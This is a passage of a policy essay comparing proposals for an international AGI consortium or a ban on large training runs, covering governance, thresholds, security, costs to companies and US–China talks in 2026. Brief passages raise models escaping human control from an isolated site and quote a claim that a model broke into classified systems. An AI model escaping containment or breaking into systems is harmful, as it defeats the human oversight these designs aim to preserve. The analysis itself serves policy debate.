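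MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and try to build equally capable versions that people could understand and keep within known limits. They would move on to stronger models only after proving these safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for new ideas. Narrow models for uses such as medical imaging or fraud detection would remain permitted everywhere. MAGIC's own first products would also be narrow, such as tools for medical research, and all members would share the results.

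In *Taking control*, published the same month, Miotti put the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft's ban also begins. MAGIC would adjust the figure as algorithms improved. In a band below the threshold, firms could train a model only after convincing a regulator that the risk was acceptably low. Governments and MAGIC would build an emergency system for halting training runs and withdrawing models, and test it regularly. Tests could include a government getting OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. MAGIC would therefore regulate other developers while running the only project exempt from its moratorium.

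Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether the plan is politically feasible or what legal rules are needed to enforce the ban. They suggest only that the United States and a few other countries could begin with national moratoriums and build a treaty on them. They also give no voting rule. These are large gaps, because an exclusive right means little if others can break the ban.

They are more open about the tension between inclusion and security. A consortium that admits every country's scientists is hard to keep secure, so they would let many states join the moratorium but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most states in the moratorium would then give up this research without being able to see what the consortium was doing.

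### Later designs

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, gives a much more detailed plan. Forethought calls the project "Intelsat for AGI" after the international body that built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would buy shares, and the project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to do the work.

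The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that comply with the rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

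The second condition matters because companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, just over two-thirds. It could then make major decisions alone unless at least four of the other founders could block them. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* omits that condition.

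Intelsat for AGI would also be less exclusive than MAGIC. Under the draft treaty, members could still train models above 10^27 FLOP with the project's approval, if overseers checked that the models could not meaningfully automate AI research. Large training runs would be licensed, and only the development of AI that can do AI research would be reserved. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that a narrower limit would leave companies free to improve useful abilities such as forecasting, which might win their support and reduce the incentive to race. The report describes the technical feasibility of such a limit as uncertain. General models that write code well already help with AI research, so the boundary would be hard to maintain.

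The two plans also differ on speed. MAGIC would wait until it had proof of safety. Forethought's project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to build a lead that would allow it to pause later.

A 2026 proposal for an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would centralise more than either. The organisation would gather most of the chips used for frontier training and inference into a few monitored sites, starting with existing data centres. States would use its models there for approved purposes and regain control of more chips as conditions became stable. Like the European Coal and Steel Community, it would have a strong executive supervised by member states. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off the computing infrastructure against the organisation's wishes.

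*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, is often grouped with the other proposals but differs from them. It proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone. The United States and China would not be members, and the partners would pool chips, researchers and data at a few core sites to avoid depending on American or Chinese models.

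The blueprint does not claim an exclusive right or ask anyone else to stop. Abecassis and colleagues write that the partnership "need not dominate the frontier" to have influence. A monopoly would also be out of reach. According to their figures, in October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had known clusters totalling about 79,000 H100-equivalents, against 231,000 in China and 1,079,000 in the United States. At the usual rate, 79,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks, so the partners could train large models, but they could not stop others from doing the same.

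| Design | Who would own it | Who would vote | Who would build | What would be exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Member states | Not specified | Its own scientists | All training above a compute threshold |
| Intelsat for AGI | States and companies, as shareholders | States, with 52% for the United States | Contracted companies | AI able to automate AI research |
| IOCCR | Member states | Member states, with a minority able to force a halt | Supervised teams at a few sites | Advanced research above a compute threshold |
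| Bridge-power partnership | Partner states | Left to the founders | Shared laboratories | Nothing |

The partnership would add a developer at or near the frontier, which by itself works against reserving the activity. It could still help bring about a reserved project. Forethought suggests that other democracies could threaten to build their own "Airbus for AGI" to persuade the United States to share control.

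### The threshold dilemma

Critics of exempting a consortium see problems with both a low and a high threshold. If the threshold is low enough that everyone is sure models just above it are safe, states will want to cross it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that models above it might escape human control, the consortium cannot safely cross it either, because such a model is dangerous whoever builds it. Critics add that people can accept a limit only if no favoured group may ignore it.

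Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) praises the idea of an international organisation to oversee a moratorium, but its draft treaty does not exempt such an organisation and leaves its creation to later negotiations.

The objection to a low threshold is the weaker side of the dilemma, because a consortium could satisfy most states by training models for them. It could not satisfy a government that wanted a model for its armed forces or code-breakers, since that government would have to ask a body that included its rivals. The temptation to exceed the threshold would also grow with time. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites forecasts that developers could train models with 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, and under a fixed low threshold only the consortium could legally train models that large.

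Supporters of a consortium answer the objection about a high threshold partly by arguing that a body without competitors can take its time. By the earlier estimate, a body allowed a thousand times more training compute than anyone else would be 20 months to six years ahead. But a complete ban would also provide time, without anyone building the dangerous model. The consortium's advantage over a ban is that it could study stronger models directly. According to Marketing AI Institute, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. He was criticising a 2025 statement that called for a ban until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe. By the same reasoning, any conditional ban would probably need some body to do the research eventually.

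A second reply is that a single project ends the race. Suppose 20 companies would each cross the threshold, and each attempt had an independent 2% chance of ending in catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be:

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

One consortium that was no more careful than the companies would run a 2% risk. The real gap between that and the companies' combined risk would be smaller, because companies that use similar methods tend to make the same mistakes. The consortium would still be a large gain over an open race, though not over a ban that held.

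Even without a race, the consortium would face internal pressure to approve research. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, predicts that the consortium's managers would come to see approving research as their job. It compares them with the NASA managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 after three delays, and with the Chernobyl operators who went ahead with a safety test after three failed attempts. The consortium would have to refuse promising proposals for decades while its scientists said the research might cure cancer.

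The designers respond by giving the power to stop to someone other than the builders, as the IOCCR's minority vote would, or by putting the burden of proving safety on the builders, as *Taking control* does. That burden is heavy because, as Miotti concedes in the same paper, AI experts do not know how to show that a powerful system is safe. A consortium that kept to this rule today would train nothing more capable than existing models, much as under a ban, but it would have a staff and a budget meant for building more capable ones.

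The remaining reply is better security. Guards and isolated networks would make theft and misuse less likely, but they would protect less against a model that its makers cannot control, since that model would already be inside. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. A purpose-built, isolated site should be harder to break out of than those systems were to break into. But Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that connecting a model to the internet makes it more capable and more commercially attractive, so members would have an ongoing reason to weaken the isolation.

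The dilemma is much weaker for someone who mainly fears misuse, because a model that can design pathogens is less dangerous in one guarded facility than in 20 companies.

### Why MIRI would prohibit first

Scher and colleagues mainly fear losing control of AI, and they would put a joint project at the end of the process. They suggest that before lifting the ban, governments might want years of successful alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and agreement among experts that its methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and on the spread of models, and a cautious, globally monitored project. This could take decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They also think governments would need years to prepare for mass unemployment and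 concentrated power even if alignment turned out to be easy.

A consortium founded before the methods exist would have no reliable standard for judging its own proposals. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares it to an international collaboration of alchemists, who could not turn lead into gold however well they cooperated. The book adds that a joint project would need a ban everywhere else anyway, so both plans begin with a ban.

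Another reply to the MIRI position is that a secret project might succeed during the ban. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might then have to either tolerate that risk or abandon the agreement and build superintelligence themselves. An existing international laboratory would give them a third choice. This is a good reason to plan a laboratory early, and perhaps to staff it for research on existing models, but it does not require letting the laboratory train stronger ones.

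### Miotti's move towards prohibition

Miotti's public position has moved in the same direction. *Taking control* imagined that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the 2023 summit and that MAGIC would enforce it. *A Narrow Path*, a later plan he co-wrote, starts with measures meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, then turns to international institutions.

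By June 2026, Miotti was calling an international prohibition "the only solution", because he saw no technical method for keeping people in control of far more capable AI. Each country would prevent development at home, and members would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders. The article mentions no consortium. He also argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing such a technology, which is hard to reconcile with exempting one builder. He repeated the call in Time that September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

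Miotti's June article does not explain the change, and it may omit a long-term plan because it is a short piece for general readers. Its diagnosis is much the same as in 2023, when *Taking control* said that the safeguards for such systems did not exist. Miotti has dropped the promise of a body that would eventually build these systems, at least from the public argument.

### Concentrated power

Ball's main objection to a sanctioned project is that it would give a group of governments, which already have armies and police, sole control over the most powerful technology ever made. Ball calls this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". Forethought also warns that if AI improved itself quickly enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice.

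Scher and colleagues reply to a similar charge against their own plan that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people at a private company would probably control superintelligence. Whether that reply also supports a consortium depends on how AI progresses. If the first developer to reach superintelligence would dominate the rest, someone will have a monopoly anyway, and it is better held by several governments watching each other than by one company. If progress is more gradual, competing companies would limit each other's power, and a consortium would create the monopoly it was meant to control. For a related reason, Forethought's plan has lost some of its author's confidence. Its author now expects a milder acceleration and thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

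Forethought proposes technical safeguards to protect the other founders from an American takeover. Half of the project's computing would be outside the United States, and each founder's leaders could shut down any of the project's data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. These safeguards would work best while a model was in storage, because operators would normally have to decrypt the weights to run it, and a government that seized the building at that moment might get them. Forethought doubts that the United States would accept shared shutdown switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own.

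China is a bigger difficulty. Forethought leaves it out of the founding group because it assumes the United States would refuse to include it, although China could join later as a minor shareholder. China would then face an American-led monopoly on a technology that could disempower it, and would have strong reason to build its own. A race between blocs would replace the race between companies, which would undercut the main argument for a single project. MAGIC, which the United States and China might found together, would avoid this, but only if they could agree on how to run it.

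### Theft, lost competition and national programmes

A single leading project would also be the most valuable target for spies. Its defenders reply that one site is easier to guard than many, and Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as having kept its work secret while employing about 130,000 people at its peak. The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. Forethought accepts that adding countries to a consortium may make security harder.

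The country hosting a single site could also seize it. The 1946 plan, Forethought and the IOCCR proposal would all split the work between countries, which reduces that risk but gives thieves more sites to target.

Some of the most useful secrets would be safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to look for ways to get the same ability from smaller models, which would be easier to understand. Outsiders who learned these methods could use them to make their largest models much stronger. MAGIC would therefore have to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states, which would slow the work it was founded to do.

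Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research could be inefficient, and that many independent groups would probably make faster progress. To remedy this, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. Forethought proposes hiring companies, which could compete for contracts. This competition would bring back some of the pressure to cut corners, though the project could judge contractors on safety as well as speed. Slower progress on capabilities is less of a loss, because slowing them is part of the purpose. The best way to limit the loss to safety research would be to let outside researchers study models below the threshold without restriction.

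Finally, a member state could send scientists to learn the methods and then bring them home to a national programme. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Hausenloy and colleagues propose non-compete clauses and secrecy agreements for MAGIC's scientists, with prison for those who disclose classified information. These agreements can deter a scientist who wants a job at a rival company, but they would do little if a government recalled its own citizen and refused to extradite them.

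Controlling chips would give better protection, because a scientist who took an improved training method home would still need a cluster to use it. But the better the method, the smaller that cluster could be.

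## Commercial and scientific costs, and whether states would accept them

States will join an agreement only if they can accept the burdens it places on them. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 kept its proposed international monopoly over atomic energy small for this reason, warning that a total monopoly "would be hard to live under". It left radioactive tracers, small research reactors and about half of future atomic power open to nations and firms. Its consultants counted these fields among the most promising, and hoped that open competition would keep the international authority's staff from becoming inbred and bureaucratic.

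An AI line would do more immediate damage to existing businesses than the 1946 plan. Nobody earned anything from atomic power in 1946, so a monopoly could take away only expected income, whereas AI companies already have large incomes and have signed contracts based on them. An AI line would do less immediate damage to permitted uses. The safe reactors would have depended on the Authority's plants for fuel, but a model's weights do not wear out, so people could use today's models for years even under a complete ban on large training runs. The losses would build up later, as people went without the better models that would otherwise have been trained.

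### Income from existing and future models

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported on in November. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter. This money came from models the companies had already trained, so a training-compute threshold that took effect now would not affect it. Reserving all inference would put the activity that produced nearly all of it under international control.

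The expected income from later models is harder to estimate, but the past year gives an upper limit. If states had banned large training runs in autumn 2025, Anthropic could have kept selling the models it had then, which were bringing in $1.4 billion a quarter. A year later its revenue was $17 billion a quarter, and the additional $15.6 billion, or 92% of the total, came from some mixture of newer models and wider use. More customers would have taken up the old models anyway, so a ban would have cost less than 92%, but nobody outside the company can say how much less. Growth has since slowed to 47% a quarter. At that rate revenue would be 4.7 times as large after another year, and by the same reasoning up to 79% of it could depend on new models.

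The 1946 division would have been much steadier, because the open share of atomic power would have stayed at about half. A dividing line for AI would at first let companies keep almost all their current income, but over time a shrinking share of what they could have earned without it.

Companies have already committed much of the income they expect. Anthropic disclosed in its filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company could hardly meet them at its present size. If a ban stopped its growth, the cloud companies, chipmakers, builders and lenders it has contracts with would bear part of the loss. Some of the investment would keep its value, because data centres built for training can also run models for customers.

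A post on the blog Continuations argues that a joint pause would leave the companies better off. No laboratory can slow down alone without losing its position, but if all of them slowed together, capital spending would fall and revenue could catch up. OpenAI's accounts give this some support. Its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, and a company that stopped training would save a large part of its costs. But the argument leaves out the contracts already signed, and investors who paid for rapid growth would not see a modest profit as a good substitute.

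Nvidia would lose the most from a line on chips. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, Xinhua reported in November, and about 93% of that, or $108 billion, came from data centres. A training threshold would remove only the demand that comes from training, while a cap on chip production at replacement level would remove far more. If an AI chip lasts five years, replacing the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI has counted would take about 4 million a year. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, so such a cap might cut its AI sales by around four-fifths. This estimate is rough because the 20 million is a count of chips, while the 23 million is a measure of computing capacity.

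| Line | Income left open | Income closed, or moved to an international body |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Sales of existing models | Sales of later models, up to about four-fifths of revenue after a year |
| Research on training methods | Sales of existing models | Savings from cheaper training |
| Large post-training runs | Light adaptation by firms and hospitals | Major upgrades of existing models |
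| Chip production above replacement | Perhaps a fifth of Nvidia's AI sales | The rest of about $108 billion a quarter |
| All inference | Almost nothing | Nearly all income from models |

The limit on post-training matters more to income than one might expect from its small compute figure, because developers now improve their products largely by training existing models further. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP, they could probably correct faults but not upgrade their models much.

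### Scientific results from unreleased models

Scientists stood to gain a great deal from the 1946 division. Small reactors would have given them neutron sources of "unparalleled intensity", and the consultants thought this might be one of the most important uses of atomic energy. Researchers needed little from the dangerous plants except fuel.

The AI model most useful for research may also be the most dangerous. Several of the best-known results of 2026 came from general models that companies had not released. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by such a model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time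 Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems were hard. Anthropic said an internal Claude model had found the core of its algorithm without human input. In December Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, using agents that ran on an internal version of Gemini 4, according to Radar Digital.

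Released models produce important results too. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old open problem by finding a fast, non-random way to work out the cheapest way to connect a network. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, they credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a public model. But public models were often unreleased a few months earlier, and all of these systems probably took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A ban at that level in 2025 would have prevented most of this work.

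A ban that began now would harm science less, because mathematicians could keep using existing models. They would lose the discoveries that the next generation of models would make possible, and nobody can estimate the value of those.

Reserving large runs would preserve more of that value. The consultants wanted small reactors spread among laboratories partly because some radioactive materials decay too quickly to ship from a distant plant. Proofs can be sent from anywhere, so an international body could accept problems from any university, run its own models on them and send back the answers. Outsiders could check many of the proofs by computer without seeing the weights. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received, and a public service of that kind would be popular.

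The service would still be a poor substitute for having the model. Similar models find ways to break encryption, so the body would have to withhold some results, and governments would suspect it of keeping the most useful ones. Research also depends on trying many ideas quickly, and scientists who have to apply before each attempt will try fewer. The consultants thought it unwise to exclude outside experts even from the dangerous work. An AI body could follow their advice by letting visiting researchers use its models on site.

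### Who would lose

Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. All other countries together had about 5%, so the losses would fall very unevenly.

The United States would give up the most, because most of the income and contracts at risk are American. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, its advantage in chips would also help little with training, since a thousand H100s can reach the limit in 12 days and any sizeable country can afford that many. American companies could still use their larger stock of chips to serve more customers.

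China would give up less. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, so an agreement would end a chip race that China is losing. However, Chinese developers would have to stop while some months behind, with no lawful way to catch up, and the government would have to admit foreign inspectors to its data centres.

Middle powers already face what Abecassis and colleagues describe as a choice between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, their suppliers can cut off service, copy sensitive data or keep the best models for themselves. If they do without, they fall behind. For a country acting alone, escaping this choice is becoming more expensive. The paper projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. A ban would therefore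 forbid something most of these countries could not afford, and it would stop the gap from widening.

Countries that have begun to invest would lose more from a ban. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Under the MIRI draft, those sites could run models but not train competitive ones, so Europe would have spent heavily on independence and still depend on foreign models. Middle powers also supply many AI researchers. Of the 100 most cited, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and a reserved project in the United States would draw more of them away.

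Among companies, the few that train frontier models would lose the most, along with their suppliers, while those that build products on existing models would lose little at first. Researchers who work on training methods could lose their entire field under a rule like Article VIII. Some of them seem ready to accept limits, since more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter of July 2026. But in the passage Lifland and colleagues quote, the signatories asked for "technical and governance tools" to pace automated AI development. That shows support for preparing to slow down, which is much easier to give than support for a ban.

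### What states could get in return

The cheapest way to compensate states for joining is to let everyone keep the safe AI applications that already exist, as Scher and colleagues propose. This reduces what a state loses by joining, but it is a weak reason to join because a state that stayed out would probably have many of the same applications.

Access to new models would be worth more, and only a reserved project or an exempted one could offer it. But a supplier's government can withdraw access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare. Any ministry or hospital that relied on them would have been without them for 19 days. A state that gave up its own development would therefore want copies of the models on its territory, or a vote on any decision to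 cut it off. Abecassis and colleagues make guaranteed access one of the main benefits of their partnership for the same reason.

States could also receive shares in the project. Goldstein and Salib, in a commentary first published in Lawfare, propose that the United States and China jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. They argue that the loser of a race might face an opponent with unassailable military dominance and could be annihilated in a war. If each country owned part of the winner, neither could lose in this way. Forethought's plan similarly sets aside a tenth of its shares for countries that comply. Joint ownership looks more attractive to China than to the United States, which would be sharing a lead it already has. The laboratories that were not chosen would get nothing.

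Another inducement is to supply chips only to members, as the MIRI draft does. This would be a strong incentive for countries that make no chips, but it is a weaker one for China than it once was. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, who are building up their own supply. He also thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind. If he is right on both counts, China has chosen to accept worse chips for independence, and would want a firm guarantee before depending on foreign ones again.

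### What governments agreed in 2026

No major government has offered to give up large training runs, but the United States and China agreed to a new round of AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. Former American officials also thought the talks could show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). The first dialogue took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

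Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington. The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what a warning would contain. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). China's official statement on the summit was one page long and gave few details (Fortune, *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

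Presidents Trump and Xi differed openly about limits on AI. Trump wrote before the meeting that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said people should always keep control of its development. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) interpreted Trump's remark as opposition to guardrails and Xi's as some openness to boundaries.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the November follow-up to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Three days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always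 take part in military decisions that use AI. Trump also warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The agreement on military decisions governs only the use of AI and leaves every form of development open. It costs neither country any income, and Bessent's account includes no way for either side to check on the other. It is therefore poor evidence that the two governments would accept a line that put a valuable activity off limits.

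The US government has gone further at home. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the government forced Anthropic's withdrawal, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

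*The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December, compares three major proposals from members of Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

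All of these measures would license or restrict AI work under one government, without reserving any of it for an international body. They still matter for an international agreement, because a state can keep a promise to stop its companies only if it is able to stop them. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could require its companies to slow down today with almost no preparation, and they suggest starting with domestic rules and expanding them into international ones.

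### Reasons to refuse and reasons to accept

The main argument for refusing is that a rival might cheat or catch up. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI also slowed his company's work that month, and wrote that competitive pressure from other American companies could not justify recklessness. Trump's view was that "whoever wins with AI wins". ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes all three, along with Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who says that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI too much as a means of competition to easily take aggressive action together.

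To address fears of cheating, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes inspectors who would work alongside staff at laboratories and data centres, question them and examine the hardware. This should make a large unapproved run very hard to hide at declared sites, but it would not help with undeclared sites, where even a hundred chips could exceed the MIRI draft's limit within months.

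A simplified calculation shows how the fear of losing a lead and the fear of catastrophe interact. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10, losing it at −10, a joint halt at 0 and a global catastrophe at −100. If the leading country has a 75% chance of winning, a race without danger is worth 7.5 − 2.5 = 5 to it. If the race has a probability d of ending in catastrophe, it is worth:

5 × (1 − d) − 100 × d = 5 − 105d

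The leading country should prefer a halt once d exceeds about 5%. The trailing country has only a 25% chance of winning, so a race is worth −5 to it even without danger. It should therefore prefer a halt at any value of d.

The risk of cheating makes a halt less attractive. At d = 6%, the race is worth −1.3 to the leader. If successful cheating by its rival would be as bad for the leader as losing the race, the leader should refuse any halt in which the chance of such cheating exceeds 13%. At d = 10%, it could accept a chance of up to 55%. At d = 1%, it should refuse even a perfectly verified halt.

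The values are invented, and the calculation ignores the chance that cheating would itself cause a catastrophe. But it helps explain why the leading country resists limits more than the trailing one, and why people who agree about inspection still disagree about joining. ABC News reports that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans over the next decade at 10%, while other analysts doubt that such a catastrophe is likely. Better inspection would not settle that disagreement. Xi's greater openness is only weak evidence of what China would sign, since a general statement about human control requires China to give up nothing.

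Some arguments for accepting limits do not depend on the risk of extinction. Lifland and colleagues argue that American limits would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil from and worse algorithms to steal. But the limits would slow only the part of China's progress that depends on American work, and the American lead would shrink to the extent that China's own research continued. A joint halt would avoid this problem and leave the United States with the best existing models.

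*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* predicts that advanced AI will spread access to weapons of mass destruction and cause waves of unemployment, whichever country develops it. The article argues that China would have strong incentives to agree to a slowdown if the United States slowed down first and offered reciprocal audits. Continuations adds that a slowdown would give China time to build up demand at home and the United States time to fix its energy supply. These benefits are real, but governments have seldom given up a military advantage for such reasons.

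Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but concede that the political will is missing. AI Frontiers expects that political will could appear rapidly once AI began to destabilise societies. By then, accepting a dividing line might cost much more. A limit on new models in autumn 2025 would have threatened the growth of a company with $1.4 billion in quarterly revenue, while the same limit now would threaten one with $17 billion in quarterly revenue and $895 billion in commitments.
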